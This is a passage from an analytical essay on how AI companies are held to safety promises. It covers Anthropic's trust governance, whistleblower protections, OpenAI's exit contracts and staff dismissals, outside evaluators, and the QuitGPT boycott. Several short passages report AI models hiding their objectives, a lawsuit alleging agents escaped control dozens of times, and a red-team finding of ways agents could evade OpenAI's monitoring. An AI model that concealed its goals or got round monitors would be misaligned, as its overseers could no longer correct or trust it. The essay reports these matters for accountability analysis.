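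The trust has a thin majority, with four of the seven board seats, but one of those four needs an additional approval, so the directors it can choose without restriction are a minority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted that the director Jay Kreps had resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei could break most ties, but not where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal.

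According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't delay a model themselves, but they can elect directors who might. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Of its four current members, one runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one used to chair the Federal Reserve and one studies physics at Harvard. They are well qualified to question executives, but it is less clear how many could tell from test results that a model was dangerous.

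### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. That may well be right, but the filing's cover page supports only part of it. The page confirms that employees will receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters, but it doesn't list those matters or mention a power to overrule the trust. Popular AI describes the employees' votes as covering "specified protections", which could mean either a power to remove the trust's authority or a power to preserve something.

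Stockholders have probably had a way around the trust from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by advisers who worked on the design, described a safeguard that let a large majority of stockholders act against the trustees. The required majority would rise as the technology grew more powerful. Critics saw this safeguard as a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

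loops found no such override in the company charter in force just before the IPO. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops presumed the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The October prospectus also sets out what happens if the trust's share goes away, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose, and Anthropic described such arrangements as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility".

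If the founders do need employees' votes to overrule the trust, the employees can also refuse. Suppose the trust's directors insisted on delaying a model and the founders wanted to remove the trust's power. Employees loyal to the safety promise could block the founders by voting no, whereas staff who petitioned Google and OpenAI had no vote that executives needed to win. But the vote would not restrain the founders if employees trusted them more than the trustees. Although the employees' special shares pay nothing, they may also own plenty of ordinary shares, and if they thought the delay would hurt those shares, their votes could work against the promise.

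### What the prospectus tells investors about staff and mission

Several of the risks Nolan found in the prospectus concern the people who are supposed to keep Anthropic to its purpose. The company acknowledges worry about catastrophic AI even "within our organization". It warns that as Claude takes over more of the work, including safety research, the company could lose track of parts of its own operations. It also says it may become worse at measuring whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at hiding their objectives.

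Employees devoted to a safety promise can still fail to enforce it if a model did the relevant work and nobody noticed the breach. An employee who does notice can at least point out that her employer has warned investors about the same danger, which makes her harder to dismiss as a crank.

Nolan also counts Amodei's reputation among the risks. If damage to his reputation would hurt the company, its shareholders, including its staff, have a financial reason to defend him. At OpenAI in 2023, admiration for Sam Altman and the value of their shares both gave employees reason to support him. The same could happen at Anthropic.

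Legally, the trust's directors could probably dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did. They would face a larger workforce with more money at stake, and employees could watch their share price fall while deciding whether to sign a letter. The trust could improve its chances by publishing its reasons on the first day, with as much evidence as it could safely release. Amodei could help by telling staff, well before any dispute, that he would accept a dismissal and did not want them to resign on his behalf. He could easily make that promise while the board supported him, but he would struggle to convince staff that he meant it if he waited until the board turned against him.

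## Whether employees can learn of a breach and speak about it safely

OpenAI's employees took Altman's side in November 2023 without having seen the memo that accused him of lying. Employees who want to enforce a safety promise often know just as little. They have to learn that the company broke the promise, then tell somebody who can act, without suffering consequences they can't bear.

### What one employee can see

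Suppose a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. One team runs the tests, another designs the safeguards, and executives decide whether to release the model. An engineer on the testing team knows her colleagues ran only half the planned tests, but she assumes somebody approved the change. The safeguards team receives a score and doesn't know how many tests produced it. The executives read a one-page summary. All of them could believe in the promise without realizing that the company had broken it.

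The wording of a promise can also make a breach hard to recognize. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An employee can hardly prove that her company broke a promise to consider something. Companies have since revised their frameworks. The grades also cover only the documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its score.

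Companies keep much of their safety evidence confidential, sometimes for good reason. Publishing a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous, and publishing a new training method would help competitors. But Katyal argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written before ChatGPT, that companies' property rights in their algorithms also keep outsiders from discovering the harm those algorithms do. She was writing mostly about discrimination, for example in hiring and lending, and proposed stronger protection for whistleblowers as one remedy.

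A company that keeps dangerous details secret can also start to suppress research because its conclusions are unwelcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what it considered appropriate to publish.

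Even officials with legal powers can struggle to get information. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims, but if they are accurate, some OpenAI employees know things that the Attorney General has been unable to find out.

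An employee who does learn of something alarming may find that it is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and that the dangers that worried AI researchers in 2024 mostly weren't violations. A researcher who thinks her company is about to train a model it can't control may have no broken law to cite, only her own judgment. The federal law on trade secrets has the same gap, because it lets people pass secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer only to report a suspected violation of law.

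### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them ever to criticize the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

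The secrecy clause made the agreement more harmful because former employees who had signed couldn't explain their silence, and outsiders could easily take it for approval.

Altman wrote almost immediately that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. He may have signed them without reading closely, but they made his explanation less convincing. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

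This is one of the clearest cases of a company changing its practice because of a protest. Within about a week, OpenAI made the specific change its critics wanted, and Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage. The coverage was especially damaging because the leaders of the superalignment team had resigned that same week. There have been no reports since then of OpenAI returning to the old terms. However, OpenAI gave up only a way of frightening people, and no money, since by Altman's account it had never carried out its threat.

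After May 2024, a former OpenAI employee could call the company reckless, but its general confidentiality agreements still barred her from publishing the test results that had led her to think so.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. None of the current OpenAI employees who signed gave a name. The letter made four requests of AI companies:

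| Request | Progress since then | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits | OpenAI dropped its exit terms. In October 2024 Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. | Both companies made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them. |
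| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline. California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. | No law requires a channel to independent experts. |
| Support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets | Senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 and kept their jobs. | OpenAI's dismissals a few weeks later left some staff unsure what they could say, according to the people it dismissed. |
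| Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | EU law protects some public disclosures. | No frontier AI company is known to have agreed to this. |

Companies have done the most to meet the first two requests, which don't require them to let anyone publish their secrets. The fourth would be the hardest for any company to accept, because an employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed. She might be wrong about that, or about the danger, and the company could not undo the disclosure. But a company that rejects the fourth request altogether can ignore an internal complaint without worrying that it will become public.

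Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to the signers but noted how little evidence they had offered. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times concerned Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He said some staff thought Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to it before anyone had tested the model properly, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signers may have offered so little because of their confidentiality agreements or because they had nothing worse to report. Outsiders could not tell which, and this uncertainty protects careless companies and prevents careful ones from clearing their names.

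### What the laws cover

Since 2024, lawmakers have tried to protect people who report AI dangers. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules are in force, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill in the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the act since August 2026 | A bill that senators introduced in May 2025 |
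| **Who is covered** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| **Which disclosures count** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
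| **Whom they may tell** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | The company or regulators, and the public in limited circumstances | Federal officials, Congress, and people inside the company who can act |
| **Remedy** | A lawsuit, a court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer | A complaint to the Labor Department and then a lawsuit, with reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

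Whether SB 53 protects the engineer who learns that her company skipped a promised safety test depends first on her job. The act covers her if she assesses catastrophic risks, but probably not if she works on the product and happens to see an email about the skipped test. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

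An older California law may give the product engineer some protection, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to officials or her managers. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so skipping a test promised in a framework could be such a violation. She would probably have no protection if the company promised the test only in a charter or a blog post. Even for frameworks, Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a breach.

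The danger also has to be large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee worried about a chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves would have to rely on other laws.

The federal bill would give American employees the broadest protection, since it would cover contractors, everyone on the staff and dangers that break no law. But neither it nor SB 53 protects someone who goes to a journalist, even though press coverage made OpenAI change its exit contracts. EU law can protect an employee who goes to the press if regulators fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The frontier companies do most of their research in the United States, however, and a researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce European rights against her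 employer.

Employees also have to prove that the company punished them for what they reported. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation, and they think this discourages everyone who remains from speaking up.

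SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. An employee only has to show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. But confidentiality rules at AI companies are broad, so a manager who wants to get rid of a critic may be able to find a real violation of them.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

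In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what whistleblowers go through. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record 58 details about each case, such as the person's motives and what happened to their career.

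Whistleblowing clearly damaged the careers of 13 of these 30 people (43%), and because some information is missing, the total could be as high as 17 (57%). Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17–30%. Between 57% and 67% suffered some kind of retaliation. At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample seemed to have a moral motive, though many also had other motives, such as a grudge. This gives some support to the idea that people act on their values when they lose something by doing so, but the sample leaves out people who kept quiet. For the same reason, it can't be used to test whether loyalty makes people less willing to report, as earlier experiments suggested.

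Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Internal complaints may usually fail, or they may often succeed and be missing from this sample, because an employee whose manager quickly fixes the problem is unlikely to become a famous whistleblower.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known people whose disclosures succeeded. Fame could bias the career figures in either direction, because dramatic retaliation makes a case more newsworthy, but famous whistleblowers can also earn a living from books and speeches more easily than obscure ones. Even a random sample of 30 could be off by about 18 percentage points either way. The study is good evidence that retaliation is a serious risk, but it isn't a forecast of an individual AI researcher's chances of facing it.

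The wrongdoing also typically lasted about three years in the 19 cases where it continued over time and had a known end date. At its early 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about 15 models in that time.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does with awards of 10–30%. They suggest a higher share for AI unless the fines are very large. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, while the engineer in the earlier hypothetical expected to lose $1.1 million by speaking up. She couldn't count on an award either, because the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. To cover AI whistleblowers' losses, lawmakers would have to raise the fines considerably or fund the awards some other way.

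### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company described a pattern of misconduct.

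A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board committee that can delay a release. In it, they denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs. They and OpenAI disagree about what the three did and why the company dismissed them.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
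|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with the outside evaluator METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to METR was his job. |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organizations | He was working on commitments between companies, removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. |
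| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |

Korbak said that he was given the reason for his firing only verbally and that OpenAI gave no details of what he had said or when. The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their work, which was partly about keeping models' reasoning readable to humans. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni said on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

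OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

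OpenAI has a reasonable case for enforcing its rules strictly. Its researchers handle information that could help a competitor or a hostile government. It would also be less willing to let outside evaluators in if it couldn't trust its staff to decide what to share with them. An employer may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against people it has dismissed, so its silence about the details proves little.

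The researchers' account is more specific, and outsiders with access to the records could check the reasons they gave. But the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well, and they could have broken a rule without realizing it. They concede that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so an honest misunderstanding is plausible.

Nobody outside the dispute knows what information the dismissed researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it or what the rules required at the time. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar lapses unrelated to safety. If it usually just warned them, the researchers' suspicions would be much more credible.

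SB 53 might not protect them even if their account is right. It probably covers them as safety researchers, but it does not list METR among the recipients of protected disclosures. The "Right to Warn" signers had asked for protected access to independent experts, which would matter in a case like this.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals could silence other people if employees can't tell what would get them fired. Suppose ten people know that a company skipped a safety test, and each has a 20% chance of telling a regulator or an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a dismissal reduces each person's chance to 5%, the chance that the breach comes out falls to about 40%. In the earlier invented example, discovery would cost the company $700 million, so the expected cost of the breach would drop from about $625 million to $280 million. These figures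 assume that each person decides independently, but real colleagues influence one another and might all stay silent.

Wang said that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumors meant to discredit the three. Gretchen Krueger, another departing employee, warned in 2024 that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI could reduce the rumors and the fear by publishing clear rules about what staff may share with outside safety organizations. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules, and OpenAI said it agreed.

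The three wrote in their letter that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that employees had posted in 2023 to support Altman. This is the kind of loyalty to stated values that is supposed to discipline a company, but by then none of the three could exert any pressure from inside.

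### Can outside evaluators take the place of whistleblowers?

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. Instead, in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic had given six METR staff employee-like access a month earlier. The researchers' letter deserves little credit for OpenAI's agreements, because Altman had promised outside evaluators more access on 12 September, before the dismissals. But the letter may have made the agreements harder to abandon.

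Evaluators avoid some of the problems that employees face. A company can't threaten their unvested shares or block their next promotion, and their job is to report problems. They can also compare several companies, which few employees can do.

Outside testing has already helped change what a company does. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could have escaped monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since written, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR's testing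 was not the only cause, because the Hugging Face break-in also gave OpenAI a strong reason to improve its monitoring.

METR published that report three weeks after the dismissals, which suggests that OpenAI was still willing to let outsiders criticize it in public. But the companies keep some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

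Redactions can be justified, but a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. A delay could matter even more, because if an evaluator finds a serious problem two weeks before a launch and agrees to wait two months to publish, the public will learn about it only after the model is in use.

Evaluators also see less than the staff do. Six people at Anthropic amount to about one for every 400 employees, even on the smaller estimate of the company's size. They can test a model or a monitoring system, but they probably won't be in the meeting where an executive tells a team to ignore a bad result. An employee who was there could tell them, if she trusted the company not to punish her. Fear of punishment therefore makes evaluators less useful, as well as discouraging whistleblowers.

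Outside evaluators depend on the company's continued consent. A company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the access agreement or narrow its scope, and an evaluator that expects this may soften its criticism to keep its access. Employees can lose their jobs for speaking, but they don't need such an agreement to learn what the company is doing.

Companies could make evaluators much more useful by promising in writing not to punish employees for anything they tell evaluators about safety. They could also let evaluators announce when a company has ended or narrowed their access. Legislators could go further and add approved evaluators to the people employees may legally report a danger to.

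## Whether users leave over safety, and whether it matters

Users see much less of an AI company's safety work than its employees do, but they can object at less risk to themselves. The company cannot fire them for complaining, and they have no unvested shares to lose. The economic model of boycotts suggests that they usually fail because other customers buy what the boycotters give up. Some boycotts have succeeded anyway, mostly by damaging a company's reputation.

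### When companies give way to a boycott

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) analyzed boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes a later study by King of 133 boycotts of 177 companies over the same years. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the sample leaves out those that none of the newspapers reported.

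In King's research, boycotts rarely hurt sales much, but they did lower share prices. A targeted company's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that people who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, and that many boycotters, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never its customers. Media attention predicted success better than the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying.

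Companies can also answer a boycott without conceding anything. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts from the same period and found that companies responded by talking more about their good works, such as charity or environmental projects, and did so more when the boycott got more coverage. But companies that had both a high reputation and a long habit of advertising their good works were less likely to respond, which McDonnell and King attribute to feeling shielded. If AI companies behave the same way, the one with the best safety reputation might take a safety boycott least seriously.

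### Goya and Bud Light

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters organized a buycott, in which people buy from a company to reward it. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, measured the combined effect on Goya's sales. They had shopping records for 33,486 households that had bought Goya products at least once in 2019 or 2020, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023).

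Goya's sales rose 22% over two weeks, after adjusting for seasons, prices and the pandemic. In heavily Republican counties they rose 56.4%. The increase was undetectable after three weeks because the new customers didn't come back. In heavily Democratic counties a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily, but Latino customers as a group did not buy less.

News coverage gave the opposite impression, since only 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott. Tuchman points out that only the 7% of American households that regularly bought Goya could boycott it, whereas any shopper could join the buycott. Some regular customers also had no good substitute for products such as its Adobo seasoning.

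Bud Light did much worse. Conservatives boycotted the beer brand after it worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post in April 2023. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales were down 28% in the following three months, with the largest losses in mostly Republican counties. By July 2024 the brand had dropped from first to third in US beer sales (Morris, 2024, *Bud Light, the former king of beer sales, has slipped to third*).

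Unlike Goya, Bud Light had no buycott to offset the boycott. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) blamed a statement by the head of Bud Light's US parent company. Beer drinkers could also switch to a very similar product at the same price, and their friends would often notice. ChatGPT has close substitutes too, but people mostly use it alone. Spotify may be a closer comparison, and Tuchman found that its subscriber numbers kept growing despite a boycott.

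### The rush from ChatGPT to Claude

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, hours after Anthropic lost its contract for refusing the military's terms. Users began urging one another to cancel ChatGPT, many under the name QuitGPT. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% from the previous day on Saturday 28 February (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

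That figure means that 3.95 times as many people uninstalled the app as on the day before. It doesn't show what share of users left, and Sensor Tower did not publish the underlying numbers.

Its other US estimates give a better sense of scale. Each figure is the change from the day before:

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
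| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not published |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not published | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% and then fell 13%, so they were about the same on Saturday as on Thursday. Claude's roughly doubled over the same two days. ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 17% over the weekend but were only 2% lower than a week earlier, so most of that drop was probably normal for a weekend.

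The worldwide figures are even less alarming for OpenAI. On Monday 2 March, daily users grew by 3% for ChatGPT and by 10% for Claude, which OpenAI's critics were recommending. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If the same ratio applied to daily users, ChatGPT gained about 18 times as many users that day as Claude did.

The campaign counted its supporters more generously. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives totals of 700,000 participants and later 1.2 million. The campaign eventually claimed 2.5 million, about 0.3% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Some participants may have joined on a website without cancelling a subscription.

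Participants had several complaints. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that some also cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group. Others disliked the advertisements in ChatGPT. Users who left over the donation might not return even if OpenAI improved its safety practices, so executives had no clear way to win them back.

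### What the boycott could have cost OpenAI

In the rough formula for when a promise holds, R is the loss of sales and reputation. The lost sales can be estimated. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers at the end of February, according to Search Engine Land, or about one for every 18 weekly users. If the campaign's 2.5 million participants subscribed at the same rate, about 139,000 of them were paying. At $20 a month, losing them all would cost OpenAI about $33 million a year. If every participant had been a subscriber, the loss would have been $600 million a year.

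The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion in late 2025, so the range is less than 0.2% to about 3% of revenue. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. A boycott near the top of the range could therefore have cost OpenAI more than the contract's direct value, but one near the bottom could not. Even the larger loss would be far smaller than the gain from staying in the race to build better models.

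OpenAI tightened the contract's surveillance clause on 2 March, two days after uninstalls jumped, which was too soon to know how much revenue it would lose. Bad publicity is a more likely reason for the haste, and King's findings fit the case well. The boycott was widely reported, and OpenAI's reputation had already suffered from its advertisements and Brockman's donation. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on the Saturday and had passed 5,000 a day by the Monday. OpenAI had no public share price, but it announced a $110 billion funding round that week, so it had investors to reassure.

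The users got the stated concession that OpenAI's staff and outside critics had also demanded, but OpenAI kept the contract. In September the Pentagon began giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). That is more people than the campaign ever claimed, though some may never use that access.

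### Whether the effect lasted

Futurism reported that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April. Some of this increase came from ChatGPT having more users. AIChief's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing and may cause problems for OpenAI's IPO* reports that monthly users grew 78% over the year to April. If there were 2.32 times as many uninstalls and 1.78 times as many users, the average user was about 30% more likely to uninstall the app in April than a year earlier, a noticeable but not drastic increase.

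ChatGPT's share of the market fell too, but the boycott can explain at most a small part of the decline, because the share was already falling almost as fast. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot app use fell from 45.3% in January 2026 to 38.1% in April, or 2.4 percentage points a month, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1%. ChatGPT's share had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 2 points a month, according to Apptopia figures reported by Fortune (2026).

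Claude's growth is harder to explain without the boycott, although Claude was already rising. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Claude had ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and had been in the top ten since. Those advertisements mocked the ones in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by letting new users bring over what another chatbot remembered about them. The Pentagon dispute then brought Claude a lot of free publicity.

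Most of that growth seems to have lasted. Claude's share of the web traffic that chatbots send to other sites more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all time low* (2026). In October, Claude received 11.7% of worldwide visits to chatbot websites, up from under 2% a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). By then, new models and business products had probably contributed more to its share than the February dispute. Still, unlike Goya's new customers, Claude's new users did not disappear within weeks.

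OpenAI recovered as well. ChatGPT's weekly users passed 1 billion in August and reached about 1.2 billion in the autumn, a third more than in February. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. According to Big Technology, OpenAI had aimed to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, so its growth had fallen short before anyone boycotted it. Daily use of chatbots as a whole had also stopped growing for a while by the spring.

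### The pledge Anthropic dropped in the same week

On 24 February, three days before Claude's downloads started to jump, Anthropic removed the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised instead to publish safety goals and risk reports.

Anthropic justified the change by pointing to how fast its competitors were moving. The new reports also have an advantage over the pause pledge, because outsiders can read and criticize them, while the pledge gave outsiders little to inspect until a crisis came.

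Critics can object that competition was the pressure the pledge had to withstand. A company with no rivals would have little reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, so it would hardly need a pledge. Critics can also object that a risk report doesn't stop a release, since Anthropic could report that a model is dangerous, release it anyway, and still keep its new promise.

Yet there is no known user campaign against Claude over the change. People were downloading Claude in record numbers and praising Anthropic for its principles. Axios mentioned a video of chalk writing outside the company's San Francisco offices that read "you give us courage".

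Users seem to have rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms and overlooked its less visible decision to drop the pause pledge, but the timing makes this hard to prove. Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February and refused the terms on 26 February. If 5% of Claude's users had left over the pledge, the new users who arrived that weekend would have hidden the loss. The best evidence would be Claude's cancellations between those two dates, which Anthropic must have but outsiders don't.

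Some users may also have known about both decisions and cared more about surveillance and autonomous weapons. That would be reasonable, since the two refusals concerned things the military wanted to do immediately, while the pause pledge concerned a danger that might never arise. Users angry about the Pentagon contract could also switch to the company that had just refused it, but a Claude user angry about the pledge had no obvious place to go, since no leading rival was offering a stronger one.

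The refusal was also a much better news story than the policy change. It involved a deadline, a threat, an angry president and a rival that took the contract the same day, while the policy change was a revision to a long technical document. If King is right that media attention determines which boycotts work, companies have more to fear from breaking a promise that makes a good news story than from breaking a more important one that gets less coverage.

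A later disclosure about the Pentagon supports this. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used records from a freedom of information lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals are one of the main ways to enforce limits on a model's use, so the request directly concerned what users had protested about in February. The records show only what the Pentagon asked for, and OpenAI may have delivered something stricter. Still, no comparable boycott followed the article's publication on 8 September. By the end of the month ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Serbian news report, *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026).

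### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

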